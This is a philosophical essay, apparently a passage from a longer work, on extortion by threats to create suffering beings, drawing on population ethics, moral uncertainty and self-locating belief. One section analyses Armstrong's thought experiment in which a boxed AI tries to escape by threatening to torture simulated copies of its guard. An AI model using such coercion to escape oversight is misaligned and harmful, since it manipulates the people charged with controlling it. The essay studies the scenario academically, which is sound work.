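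The preference doesn't have to be kind, either. Suppose Bob is spiteful and hates the thought of happy people. Alice could threaten to create some, and she would have the same leverage over him as she has over the altruist, although most people would hope that he refused to give in. Threats to create suffering are different because carrying them out hurts somebody besides the target. The pebble lover could solve his problem by losing interest in pebbles, but if the altruist stopped caring about suffering, the beings Alice had already created would be no better off.

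Distance is a poor guide to whether caring about something leaves a person open to threats, although the argument seems to support the same reader's rule of thumb that the farther away a thing is, the crazier it is to care about it. Someone who cares intensely about a star in another galaxy is quite safe because nobody can do anything to it, but neighbours can threaten someone who minds what they do in their own kitchens.

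Common forms of limited concern differ considerably in how exposed they are to these threats. If a father cares only about his family, a stranger can't easily create more people he cares about, so the threatener has to reach those he already loves. There are only so many of them, which limits his possible loss, as it is limited for someone who cares only about himself. That limit may still be far above the value of everything he owns, and a kidnapper holding one of his children can get him to give up all his possessions.

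Patriotism gives similar protection on a larger scale. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, observes that many Americans may agree that charitable dollars go further overseas but still prefer to give at home, because they care much more about people in their own country. About 4% of American giving in 2015 went to international causes. Alice has little leverage over a donor with these priorities, because the new beings in her building would not be his fellow citizens. But patriots often care about symbols too, and anyone can buy some cloth, sew a flag and burn it. A patriot who would pay to prevent that can be threatened in the same way as the pebble lover.

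Concern that fades with physical distance protects Bob only from threateners who can't move. Suppose suffering on the other side of the world matters to him only 1% as much as suffering next door. He would pay $10 to prevent a being-year there, and Alice's threat ratio drops from 200 to 2. She can restore it by renting the house next door. The father's partiality depends on who the victim is, which Alice can't change by moving. Social distance is more like the father's case. The same review of charitable giving reports four studies in which people judged it less morally acceptable to give to distant strangers than to people closer to the donor. In an economic game, they also put less trust in those who had helped a stranger over family or friends. The studies concerned ordinary helping, but if the judgement carries over to ransoms, a man who spent his family's savings on Alice's creatures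 would lose some of his friends' trust as well as the money, which gives him another reason to refuse.

Religious concern about desecration can work either way. If a believer cares about one particular relic, a threatener has to steal it first, and the threat resembles a kidnapping. If he cares about every copy of a holy book, a threatener can print copies and burn them. But he may think that burning a hundred copies is hardly worse than burning one. Alice then can't increase his loss much by printing more, as she could when Bob was adding up being-years.

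Believers also share their values with many other people. Baumann suggests that threatening values that powerful agents share is less attractive if those agents can retaliate, and someone who threatens to burn holy books may provoke millions of people. Only people who object to extortion as such would help the pebble lover. How much support Bob gets depends on the victims Alice chooses. Many people would be outraged if she tormented dogs, but he might have to face her alone if she chose creatures that hardly anyone else cares about.

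## Whether a being that does not yet exist counts

Bob can hate suffering and still think that paying Alice not to create a hundred beings would prevent no harm. Nobody in her building is in pain now, and if he pays, the beings will never exist, so none of them will be better off. Premise 1 therefore has to include the view that it is bad when a miserable being comes into existence, as well as concern for those who already suffer. Philosophers who work on population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist, disagree about that view.

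### Totals and averages

A total utilitarian thinks the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. A life in which the bad outweighs the good lowers that sum, so a threat to create one matters to him even though the being doesn't exist yet. If each of Alice's hundred beings would have a well-being of −50, refusing makes the world worse by 5,000 units.

*Population Ethics*, an online survey of the field, also describes critical-level theories, which adjust the total view so that positive well-being counts only above some baseline. The usual version subtracts that baseline from the well-being of each new being. With a baseline of 5, a being at −50 counts as −55, and a being at 2 counts as −3. Alice could therefore threaten someone who holds this theory by saying she will create beings who would be mildly glad to be alive.

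For an average utilitarian, the answer depends on how well everyone else is doing. Suppose *N* people have an average well-being of *A*, and Alice adds *n* beings at level *w*. The average falls by *n*(*A* − *w*)/(*N* + *n*). The size of the population makes almost no difference to Bob's decision. In a world of ten billion people, a hundred new beings hardly change the average, but the same ten billion also dilute any good his $1,000 could do for existing people. The strength of the threat depends on the gap between *A* and *w*. If the existing average is 10, creating a being at −50 is about as bad by his standard as taking 60 units from somebody who already exists. When the existing average is above zero, an average utilitarian therefore has slightly more to fear from Alice than a total utilitarian has. In this example, she could even threaten Bob with beings at 2, whom a total utilitarian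 would welcome.

If the existing average is −60, the threat backfires. Adding beings at −50 would raise the average, so Bob should hope that Alice carries out her threat. His loss is also limited, because the average can never fall below the level of the beings she adds. The aliens' hundred copies for each citizen would have lowered an average of 10 to about −49, close to that limit. The survey also lists variable-value theories, which behave like the total view when the population is small and like the average view when it is large. In a world as populous as ours, people who hold these theories would respond to Alice much as an average utilitarian does.

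In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) thought it was a mistake to count additions to the population this way. He imagined a king who tells the people of Fervia that their general happiness is about to increase, because a city of extremely happy Martians will join the country. Average happiness goes up, but no Fervian becomes happier. By the same reasoning, nobody becomes less happy when Alice adds miserable beings. Narveson still held that people have a duty not to have a child who would be miserable, so he needed another argument for that duty.

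### Suffering-focused views and the procreation asymmetry

Suffering-focused views give priority to reducing suffering, and on the strictest of them nothing else matters. Alice's threat clearly moves people who hold suffering-focused views. Those who hold the strictest views can still reply that a charity would prevent more suffering for the same money, but they can't argue, as a total utilitarian can, that creating happy lives would do more good.

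A theory about what makes a life go well can lead to a similar position. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* describes views on which untroubled contentment is at least as good as intense pleasure, so no life is positive in itself. On these views, it is bad to create miserable lives but not good to create happy ones.

Many people believe, without holding any such theory, that the prospect of a life worse than no life at all is a strong moral reason not to create a person, while the prospect of a life worth living is no reason, or only a relatively weak one, to create him. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named this combination "the Asymmetry". It is now usually called the procreation asymmetry, and Frick (2014) defends it at length in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*.

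The asymmetry can apply to Bob even though its name suggests a principle for would-be parents and he isn't creating anyone. *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist* (McMahan, 2009) states the first half more broadly, saying that if a person's life would be miserable, people also have a reason to prevent that person from existing. Paying Alice is a way of doing that, so her threat gives anyone who accepts this version of the asymmetry a reason to pay.

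Narveson's argument for the duty leads to the same result. It depends on how people can break a duty. A childless couple can't break a duty to reduce suffering towards a child they don't have, but if they have a miserable child, somebody suffers whose suffering they could have prevented. Staying childless wouldn't break a duty to make everyone as happy as possible either, for the same reason. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out her threat, there will be a hundred beings whose suffering he could have prevented. Narveson also mentions a duty not to inflict misery, but only Alice would break that one.

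McMahan doubts that anyone has justified the asymmetry. He considers explaining it by the common belief that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit him, but replies that this belief still leaves some reason to benefit people. It therefore supports only a "Weak Asymmetry", on which there is some reason to create happy people but a stronger reason not to create miserable ones. This explanation would also help Bob. If creating miserable beings is wrong because it harms them, Alice does the harming, and Bob only fails to stop her. Many people who would never hurt a stranger don't think they must give up much to stop someone else from doing so. But McMahan thinks the reason not to create miserable beings must be impersonal, since nobody benefits when a miserable being is never created. An impersonal reason comes from the world being worse, not from anyone being worse off, so it applies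 to Bob as well as to Alice.

People who hold the asymmetry are therefore vulnerable to threats to create miserable beings, but not to offers to create happy ones. If Alice offered to create a hundred blissful beings for $1,000, a total utilitarian might well accept. Someone who holds the asymmetry would refuse, although he might pay the same amount to stop her from creating a hundred miserable ones.

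### Strict person-affecting views and the two-step case

On a strict person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody who exists anyway. A miserable life is bad for the person who lives it, but "worse" implies a comparison, and if Alice creates nobody, there is nobody for whom that is better. Bob can therefore ignore her threat. McMahan points out that on this view, apart from effects on other people, it doesn't matter morally whether one creates a happy person or a miserable one, and he thinks a view with this implication cannot be true. Some early defenders replied that the view would at least require people to end a miserable life as soon as it began. McMahan answers that sometimes nobody would or could end the life until the person had suffered greatly, so at least in those cases there is a moral reason not to create them. Alice's building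 would probably be such a case, since she controls who gets in.

Even someone who accepts all this gets little protection. Suppose Bob holds the strict view and Alice knows it. On Monday she threatens to create a hundred beings and torture them unless he pays, and he ignores her. On Tuesday she creates them but leaves them unharmed. On Wednesday she threatens to torture them unless he pays. The beings now exist whatever he does, and being tortured would be worse for them than being left alone. This is an ordinary hostage threat, and Bob's view gives him the same reason to pay as if she had kidnapped a hundred strangers.

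The strict view does make Bob more expensive to threaten. In the earlier example, Alice spends her $500 only if Bob refuses, so the threat is worth making if his chance of paying is above one third. If she must spend $200 of the $500 on creating the beings before he will take the threat seriously, his chance of paying has to be above 38%. If she must spend all of it in advance, it has to be above one half. Somebody might also rescue the hundred victims once they exist.

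In some cases, the strict view protects Bob even after Alice starts creating victims. Suppose she creates beings with an incurable, painful condition. On Monday they don't count for Bob because they don't exist yet, and by Wednesday they will be in pain whether he pays or not. (He might pay her to end their lives.) Alice has a similar problem if each being lives for one minute in agony and she then replaces it with another. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think that minds running on computers could come and go quickly, because their owners could delete them and immediately start newer ones. If Alice replaced her victims this quickly, Bob's payment could only spare beings that didn't exist yet, so on the strict view he could watch for years without having a reason to pay. To have leverage over him, she would need victims that live long enough for his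 payment to help them.

She may also not need to wait until Tuesday. Suppose she arranges to create the beings whatever Bob does, so that only the torture depends on his answer. Then, like the people who will one day live near the buried poison, they will exist anyway, so on Monday they already count. *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* points out that a decision to create someone doesn't guarantee that the person will exist, because people change their minds, so it isn't enough for her to say she has decided to create them. Bob could avoid this by counting only those who are alive when he chooses, but then he would also have to ignore everyone the poison will kill.

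### Whether the target should act at the first step

Suppose Alice asks for $300 on Monday, and Bob expects her to ask for $1,000 on Wednesday. He knows he will pay on Wednesday, because there will be a hundred beings to protect. The beings give him no reason to pay on Monday, but doing so would save him $700. Because he foresees Wednesday's demand, Alice has leverage over him on Monday, even though he still doesn't care whether she creates anyone.

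If she would ask for the same amount on both days, he should wait, since she may be bluffing or may decide that creating the beings is too much trouble. If he expects to refuse on Wednesday as well, perhaps because she will want more than he could bear to give, he has no reason to act on Monday, and he will let her create beings whose torture he will find terrible on Wednesday.

Paying early has an odd result that matches a problem Johan Gustafsson describes in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, published in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2024). Gustafsson argues against W. V. Quine's claim that only the interests of actual people matter, including future people who will exist. In his example, one person has a well-being of 3 if nobody else comes into existence. If the agent creates a second person, he must then choose between two divisions: 2 for the first person and 5 for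 the second, or 4 for the first and 1 for the second. Once both exist, he should choose 2 and 5, which has the larger total. Foreseeing this, he doesn't create the second person, because the first person, the only one who counts, would drop from 3 to 2. Yet the first person could have had 4 if the agent had created the second and then chosen the other division. Gustafsson concludes that ignoring merely possible people can leave actual people worse off.

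Bob is in the same situation. If he pays $300 on Monday, the beings never exist, so only his own interests matter, and refusing on both days would have been better for him. He can't get that outcome, because by Wednesday the beings will count and he will want to pay.

Quine's version also has the odd result that what somebody ought to do can depend on what he is in fact going to do, which philosophers call "normative variance". If Bob is going to refuse on Monday, Alice will then create and torture the beings. That makes them actual future beings who count, so he ought to pay. But if he is going to pay, they will never exist, and he has no reason to pay for their sake.

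Bob has a better reason to act on Monday than saving $700. Narveson compares creating people to making promises. People have a duty to keep their promises but no duty to make as many as possible. The comparison also suggests that nobody should make a promise he knows he will break. If Bob expects that on Wednesday he will owe the beings help and fail to give it, he has a reason on Monday to prevent that. This seems right, but the strict view rules it out, since Bob would be acting because of what would happen to beings whose existence depends on his choice. If he accepts this reason, he has in effect adopted the procreation asymmetry, and Monday's threat works on him.

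### Lives that are bad in part

So far, Alice has threatened to create beings with miserable lives. She could instead threaten to create beings whom she would torture for one month of every year, but who would enjoy the other eleven so much that their lives would be well worth living.

This raises the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. McMahan explains that who a person is depends on when his parents conceived him, because at another time they would have had a different child. A large social policy changes the timing of many conceptions, so after several generations there may be nobody alive who would have existed without it. If the policy has made life worse but still worth living, those people can't complain that it made them worse off. The same problem arises when a woman has a temporary condition that would give any child she conceives now a disability.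 If she waits, she will have a healthy child, but a different one, so the child she has now is not worse off because she didn't wait.

Alice's beings can't complain that Bob's refusal made them worse off, since they would not have existed if he had paid. A total utilitarian would be pleased that she created them. An average utilitarian would object only if their lives fell below the existing average. Someone who cares only about suffering would object to the month of torture and give no weight to the other eleven months. If Bob held that last view, Alice could also threaten to have ordinary children, since they will have toothaches and lose people they love.

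For someone who holds the asymmetry, the answer depends on how far the good months make up for the bad one. McMahan says that the goods in a possible life have a "canceling" function, which means they offset the bads in that life even though they are no reason to create it. If the good months fully offset the bad one, Bob has no reason to pay. McMahan thinks goods may offset bads only partly, in which case a life must contain clearly more good than bad before it is permissible to create it. He also notes that most people think it wrong to hurt someone intentionally to give him an equal benefit, unless he consents. Alice hurts her beings intentionally to make money from Bob, so the good months are an even poorer excuse. A person who holds the asymmetry could reasonably deny that they cancel the torture.

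All of this assumes that Bob must accept or reject each life as a whole. Once the beings exist, Alice can offer to leave out the torture, and then every view discussed here gives him some reason to pay. Even if Bob is a total utilitarian and is glad that the beings exist, he would pay to spare them the month of torture. Without the prospect of a demand, they would not have existed, and by his values that would have been worse than what happens if he refuses. Alice can therefore get his money even though, by the no-demand baseline, she hasn't threatened him.

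Some views take into account that Alice could have left out the torture. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (2025) discusses a "restricted neutrality", based on Narveson's slogan that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. This view is neutral about adding happy people only if no other outcome would be better for them. Alice's beings don't meet this condition, since she could create them without torturing them. Parfit's cases can meet it, because the child with the disability could not have been born without the disability.

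Alice can copy Parfit's cases more closely. Suppose she will create ten very happy beings if Bob pays and ten different, barely happy ones if he refuses. A total utilitarian has a reason to pay. On the strict view, Bob never has one, provided Alice can't improve the second group's lives after creating them. Narveson later added a rule that people who have decided to have a child should have the happier one if they can choose. If this rule also covered Alice's choice, it would give Bob a reason to pay. McMahan objects that the rule doesn't fit the rest of Narveson's theory, since breaking it makes no existing person worse off.

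### Doubt about what counts

Few people are certain which of these views is correct, and Alice can take advantage of this by raising the number of victims. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord consider people who are unsure and choose whatever has the highest expected moral value. As the number of lives at stake grows, these people increasingly choose what the total and critical-level views recommend, even if they think those views are probably false. Suppose Bob is 90% confident in the strict view and gives the total view 10%. If he were sure of the total view, he would count Alice's hundred being-years as a $100,000 loss. He now counts them as a $10,000 loss, which is still ten times what she is asking for. This assumes that he can measure losses under different moral theories on one scale, which is disputed.

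Doubt about moral status, or whether a being matters for its own sake, works similarly. If Bob is certain that simulations or insects can't suffer, his expected loss is zero however many Alice creates. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that they can, his expected loss is a tenth of what it would be if he were certain they could, and Alice can make up the difference by creating ten times as many. More generally, if *q* is the chance that her beings suffer, *n* the number of being-years, and *v* what he would pay to prevent one year of certain suffering, his expected loss is *qnv*.

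A thousand being-years at $5 each would cost the threatener $5,000, five times what she would gain, so the threat would be worth making only if Bob's chance of paying were above five in six. But she may not need to cancel the whole discount, since a hundred being-years would still give Bob an expected loss of $10,000, the same as the button did. Her costs may also fall. Shulman and Bostrom note that anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, and that computing hardware has become enormously cheaper. Breeding ten times as many insects is probably not very expensive either.

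The offset also requires Bob to regard ten times as many victims as ten times as bad. This is controversial if the victims are identical copies. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. Someone who thinks the second run adds nothing would be unmoved by extra copies, so Alice would have to make her victims different from one another. The offset also fails for someone who thinks that no number of insects could matter as much as one human being.

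The threat scales with the number of minds only if Bob's 10% does not shrink as that number grows. If Alice saves money by making each mind simpler, he may reasonably think it less likely that any of them can suffer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that significant consciousness needs significant computation, so running ten times as many minds on the same computer may add little to his expected loss. They also suggest that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. If so, Bob can't give Alice's beings less weight simply because she made them for a threat.

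Finally, Bob must treat a 10% chance of a large loss as equivalent to a certain loss a tenth as large. If he is unsure whether simulations can suffer at all, then either all of Alice's thousand creatures would suffer or none would, and there is a 90% chance that he would be paying to protect nobody. If he thought that about one in ten of her creatures could suffer, he could be almost sure that roughly a hundred would. His expected loss is the same in both cases, but a person who disregards unlikely disasters might refuse in the first and pay in the second.

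Even if all these assumptions hold, threatening to create more victims doesn't help Alice against a consistent altruist. Suppose, as before, that a charity can prevent a being-year of suffering for $10, and that nobody doubts that the beings it helps can suffer. When Bob was also certain that Alice's beings could suffer, it made sense for him to pay her up to twice what it would cost her to carry out the threat. If he thinks there is only a 10% chance that they can suffer, he should pay at most a fifth of her cost. Creating ten times as many victims raises both his limit and her cost tenfold, so he should never pay her as much as she would have to spend.

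## When self-regarding agents can be threatened by creating someone

General Thud and the self-regarding Bob had nothing to lose, whatever anyone else created. Stuart Armstrong's 2010 thought experiment "The AI in a box boxes you" casts doubt on whether this is true of every self-regarding agent.

Dave is guarding an artificial intelligence that can only compute and exchange text with him through a terminal. After failing to persuade him to let it out, it threatens that if he still refuses, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each one for a thousand subjective years. A selfish guard might not care, but the AI adds that it will start every copy in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, have it repeat his experiences since then, and torture only the copies that decide not to release it. It then asks how certain he is that he is outside the box. Armstrong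 also has readers consider a Dave who knows from the AI's design that he can trust it.

Each copy will sit at what looks like the same terminal and read the same threat, so Dave can't tell from what he sees or remembers whether he is a copy. Thud knows he isn't in one of the spheres because he isn't in agony, but Dave can't use the same reasoning, because the torture starts only after a copy refuses.

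### Dave's chance of being a copy

The simplest case is one where the copies already exist. If there are *N* of them and Dave gives equal credence (degree of belief) to being each of the *N* + 1 guards, his chance of being the original is 1/(*N* + 1). With a million copies, that is about one in a million, and he should expect about 999.999 years of torture if he refuses. Even with a single copy, he should expect 500 years.

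Releasing the AI may also be bad for him, since it might take everything he owns. Let *R* be that loss, measured in the years of torture he would find equally bad. He suffers it only if he is the original, so the expected harm to him is *R*/(*N* + 1) if he releases the AI and 1,000*N*/(*N* + 1) if he refuses. He should refuse only if *R* is greater than 1,000*N*. With a million copies, a free AI would have to be worse for him than a billion years of torture to justify refusing.

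An altruist who gave equal weight to the original and to every copy would get the same answer, because he would compare one person's loss of *R* with a thousand years of torture for each of *N* people. Dave cares only about himself, but he doesn't know which of these people he is, so he has to consider what happens to all of them. He has no such reason to consider anyone he knows he isn't, so the AI couldn't move him by threatening copies of his neighbour.

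The AI in Armstrong's version says that it *will* create the copies if Dave refuses, and this timing can make a large difference. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that identical copies decide alike, and that the two standard decision theories disagree about whether an agent may use this fact. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, while evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence of. If Dave may use the fact, he can reason that a guard who releases the AI must be the original, since the original would have released it too and no copies would ever exist. He therefore loses *R* for certain if he releases it, and he should refuse if *R* is worse than about a thousand years of torture, rather than a billion. The AI does better against a guard who reasons this way if it makes the copies first.

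### Must he give equal credence?

Six years earlier, Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* had described a similar threat. Dr. Evil is about to bomb the Earth from an impregnable station on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has built a replica of the station and put a duplicate of him inside. The duplicate is reading the same message, and the Force will torture him unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil doesn't care about duplicates. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should surrender anyway, because he ought to be equally confident that he is the duplicate and that he is Dr. Evil.

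Elga's principle covers only people who live in the same world and whose experiences are indistinguishable, so it doesn't require anyone to think he is as likely to be a brain in a vat as an ordinary person. Elga defends it with a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate in his sleep after tossing a coin with a 10% chance of heads. In one version, only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Elga claims that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads 10%. But the person who wakes is Al only if the coin landed heads, so if he had already thought he was more likely to be Al, he would now have to give heads more than 10%. His credence in heads can stay at 10% only if he thought the two identities equally likely to begin with.

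Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this is circular. If a man starts out 90% sure that he is Al, waking up under these rules should raise his credence in heads from 10% to 50%, which is consistent. They still find equal credence reasonable when there is no reason to favour either identity. They also agree that Dr. Evil should surrender, assuming he fears torture more than he enjoys his evil plans.

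Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, goes further and denies that this kind of ignorance justifies any precise probability. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot the same probability, but nobody has a comparable reason to give a precise probability to a nuclear attack this century. Weatherson thinks that not knowing which duplicate you are is like the nuclear case, so a range such as 20% to 80%, or even 0% to 100%, may be appropriate. Dave then doesn't have to accept the one-in-a-million figure, but this doesn't reassure him, because with the widest range his expected torture could be anything from nothing to a thousand years.

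The most radical objection comes from Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*. Biological processes determine when a person wakes up, so someone unsure of the time he woke can try to match his credences to those processes. But no process placed Dave in one position rather than another. The guard and the copies all exist, and there is no further physical fact for his credences to match. Adlam concludes that reason doesn't favour any division of credence, and that in practical matters these credences simply express a person's goals. The calculation above fits this view, since equal credence led Dave to act like someone who cared equally about every copy. If Adlam is right, a Dave who cares only about the man outside the box is free to act as if he were certain to be that man, so his selfishness doesn't oblige him to give in.

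A less radical option is to give more credence to positions in which one isn't deceived. A copy of Dave is badly deceived, because it believes it is in a room with a computer when it is inside one. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) represent this kind of bias by a discount factor in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*. With a factor of 0.1, Dave gives each copy a tenth of the credence he gives the original. This helps if there is only one copy, because it lowers his chance of being that copy from a half to one in eleven. But with a million copies, his chance of being the original is still only about one in a hundred thousand.

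The bias also has the drawback of skewing the probability that someone gives to a fair coin toss. In an example that Dogramaci and colleagues use, one person sits in a green room on Monday and then dies, and somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, a second person sits in a green room on Tuesday. If it lands heads, the second person sits in a white room under green light and is deceived about the colour. Anyone who knows it is Monday should think heads and tails equally likely, because the coin hasn't been tossed yet. The Monday position therefore gets the same weight, say 1, under both outcomes. With a factor of 0.1 for the deceived position, the Tuesday position gets a weight of 1 under tails but 0.1 under heads, so the totals are 2 for tails and 1.1 for heads. Someone who knows the set-up and sees green, but doesn't know the day, then has to give heads a probability of about 35%,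 even though the coin is fair.

Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, still defends a version of equal credence restricted to positions within one world. According to Dogramaci and colleagues, Builes prefers something like a rule that compares only people who exist at the same time. Such a rule wouldn't require Dave to give equal credence to being a copy that the AI makes later, so the AI has another reason to make the copies first.

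None of these writers shows that Dave would be irrational to worry, and the threat can work on any guard who does worry. If he thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a copy, refusing still means an expected ten years of torture.

### Buttons that do nothing and copies that may not exist

Dave might reply that the threat makes no sense, because a copy's decision can't release the AI and the AI can't torture the original. Both claims are true, but they don't give a selfish man a reason to refuse, since a copy that chooses release avoids the torture even though its choice has no effect outside the computer. The reply does show that the AI gains nothing by torturing a copy that has already refused, which is a reason to doubt that it would carry out the threat.

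Dave can also doubt that the AI has made any copies. It has seen only what he typed, which is hardly enough to reconstruct his brain. It could invent a guard with a made-up childhood, and this guard wouldn't know that his memories were false. But if Dave's memories are invented, much of what he believes about the world is false, and Elga allows people to give very little credence to such hypotheses. The equal-credence principle applies only when the copies really share his memories and experiences. If Dave can reach the off switch in ten seconds, the AI would also have to run each copy about three billion times faster than real life to fit in a thousand years.

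How much these doubts help depends on an unsettled question about probability. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes two approaches to a case where a demon simulates an agent only if a coin lands tails. "Halfing" keeps the credence in tails at one half and divides it between the agent and the simulation, so the chance of being simulated is one in four. "Thirding" gives more credence to possibilities that contain more copies of the agent, so the chance is one in three. The difference is much larger when there may be many copies. If Dave thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI has made a million copies of him, halfing gives him about a 1% chance of being one of them, and thirding gives him 99.99%. Doubts do little to protect a guard who uses thirding, because the AI can overcome them by claiming more copies.

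Dave could also reason in the opposite direction. If he is confident that he is an ordinary man in an ordinary room, and also accepts equal credence, he has to conclude that the million copies probably don't exist. Dogramaci and colleagues point out that this kind of inference is odd. By the same reasoning, someone who saw engineers about to perfect a technology for putting people's brains in vats would have to become very confident that it would fail, or that humanity would end first.

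An AI has no reason to copy a guard if it can predict that he will always refuse. But this is an answer to threats in general, and doesn't show that the guard has nothing to lose. Dr. Evil could have defended himself in a stranger way, by installing hundreds of brains in vats on his station, each with the same experiences as his, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. If he had two hundred of these and the Force had one duplicate, he would be two hundred times as likely to suffer for surrendering as for refusing. The Force could respond by making thousands of duplicates, and he could then install millions of brains. Elga is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on this "brain race".

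The AI never gains any power over the body or property of the man outside the box, but he may still free it. So a threatener doesn't have to gain control of something that belongs to a self-regarding target. But if Dave gives in, it is because he fears that he himself will suffer. A robber with a toy gun also frightens someone he can't hurt, but he has to deceive his victim. Even if the AI tells Dave the truth about everything, Dave still won't know whether he is the one in danger.

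### Rivals, screams and public opinion

A new being can matter to a selfish person in more ordinary ways. Suppose a man expects to inherit his unmarried uncle's estate. The uncle doesn't want children, but says he will father a son unless his nephew pays his gambling debts. The nephew may well pay, even though nobody would suffer if he refused and the boy might have a happy childhood. The nephew doesn't own or control the estate yet, so it isn't among his holdings. The contrast therefore has to cover what a self-regarding agent expects to have as well as what it already has.

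With that correction, created rivals are not a counterexample. The uncle can threaten his nephew because the law would give the uncle's son a claim to the estate. Alice can't threaten Bob by creating just anyone, but she could threaten to create a duplicate of him who remembers his passwords and can sign his name, because that would put his house and savings at risk. The number of rivals also matters much less to a self-regarding target than the number of victims does to an impartial one, since once the uncle has one son, a second would take little or nothing more from the nephew.

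Alice can also threaten Bob with distress, which doesn't require taking anything. If Bob can't bear the sound of screaming, she can make him miserable by creating someone in the next house and hurting them. He may pay her to stop even if he doesn't care what happens to the victim. He is still self-regarding by the definition used here, because his own experiences are at stake. Earplugs would solve his problem, but an impartial person would pay to stop the suffering even if he never had to hear it.

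Some people suffer merely from knowing that others are in pain, even if they can't hear them. But if Bob minds only his own distress, a convincing lie that the victims are safe would be as good for him as their safety. Alice could also deceive him without creating anybody, since a recording of actors would upset him just as much as real screams. A threatener needs real victims only if the target, or someone whose opinion matters to the target, may find out whether they exist.

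This is often the case when a reputation is at stake. A mayor who cares only about his office might give in to a man who plans to breed dogs and torment them, because voters who love dogs could remove him if they heard that he refused. A self-regarding agent who depends on other-regarding people is therefore exposed to some of the threats that work on them, though he can lose only what those people can take from him. The mayor would let the dogs suffer if he could keep it out of the newspapers. He would also refuse the threatener's demand if the voters hated giving in to extortionists more than they loved dogs. Thud's position is similar, since a public that cared about the copies could make him lose his job.

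### People who regard copies as themselves

The hardest case for the contrast is an agent who knows exactly which person he is but thinks that copies of him are also him. Many people would say that nothing done to a copy can hurt them. Others think that memory and character, not particular atoms, make someone the same person from one day to the next. On that view, if a copy of Dave made tonight will have his memories and character, he has as much reason to care about it as about the man who will wake up in his bed tomorrow.

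If Dave accepts this second view, the AI can threaten him without making him unsure of anything. It can announce that it will copy him tonight and torture the copy, and he will expect the pain as his own. He is still self-regarding, but others can now create what he counts as himself with their own resources, just as they can create the suffering that an impartial person minds. If he thinks that a million tortured continuations are a million times as bad as one, his possible loss has no fixed limit either. He could instead divide his concern equally among his continuations, and then his loss could never exceed one person's torture.

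He still has one protection that an impartial person lacks. Nobody can copy him without detailed information about his brain, which he may be able to keep private.

### A more accurate contrast

These cases suggest that the contrast between self-regarding and impartial agents should concern what the target believes is at stake, not what the threatener can get hold of, as originally stated. A threat to create someone can move a self-regarding agent only if the agent thinks that creating them may make its own life go worse, whether through its experiences or through what it has or expects to have. "Its own life" includes every life the agent thinks may be its own or regards as a continuation of its own. An impartial agent only needs to believe that somebody will suffer.

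Self-regarding agents are therefore not immune, but they still differ greatly from impartial ones. To threaten a self-regarding person, the threatener has to connect the new being to that person, by making it resemble him, giving it a claim on his property, putting it where he will hear it, or telling people whose opinion he needs. These connections are mostly useless against anyone else. A copy of Dave doesn't frighten Thud, and the nephew's new cousin doesn't worry the mayor. But a threatener can use a single building full of suffering strangers against every impartial person who believes it exists.

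The aliens could have tried this on Thud. They would have needed a simulated bedroom for each copy of him and a record of his brain. Unlike the people they did copy, he had apparently never put such a record on the internet. They would also have had to leave the copies in peace until each had heard the ultimatum and decided whether to go back to sleep.

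## What makes such a threat believable

Alice's threat works only if Bob believes she would carry it out. Creating a hundred being-years of suffering would cost her $500, and once Bob has refused to pay her, she gains nothing by spending the money. If he notices this, he may refuse no matter how much he cares about suffering.

Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists what makes extortion more or less feasible. Its examples concern money and people who already exist. Four of its factors largely determine whether a target should believe a threat: the resources needed to carry it out, whether the threatener can commit to it, how it affects later dealings, and how other people react. A threatener who would create her victims has an advantage on the first factor, but the other three are often less favourable to her.

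### Going ahead after a refusal

A threat is easier to believe when it costs little to carry out. If carrying it out cost Alice $5,000, Bob could expect her to back down, but if it cost $50, she might do it out of irritation alone. Baumann notes that extortionists might also hold back if their own values overlap with the target's. If Alice has enough compassion to give $20 to prevent a being-year of suffering, carrying out her threat would be as bad for her as losing $2,500, not $500. Bob therefore has a reason to find out what her values are.

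Alice needs a reason to carry out her threat even if doing so costs her little. Baumann suggests that a pure causal decision theorist, who considers only what an act brings about, might be unable to commit to carrying out a threat, so targets could ignore such an agent. Alice therefore has to bind herself before Bob answers. She could build a machine that she can't stop and that starts creating the beings on Friday unless his money has arrived. She could also use escrow, which *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) suggests for honest bargains between people with different moral views. Each side deposits money and forfeits it by breaking the deal. If Alice deposited $600 that she would lose by not carrying out the threat after Bob refused, spending $500 on the beings would be cheaper. But she would have to find somebody willing to hold the money on those terms.

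Software might make such a threat more believable. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement between parties who distrust each other. The parties could build one together, or one party could design it and the other inspect it. Bostrom and Shulman also think AI could make commitments credible where bargaining now involves threats of extortion, although they hope this would discourage such tactics. But a bot that enforced Alice's threat would have to convince Bob, who has no reason to help by studying its code and may not even open her letters. Baumann also considers it a factor whether a threatener can get a message to somebody who doesn't want to receive it.

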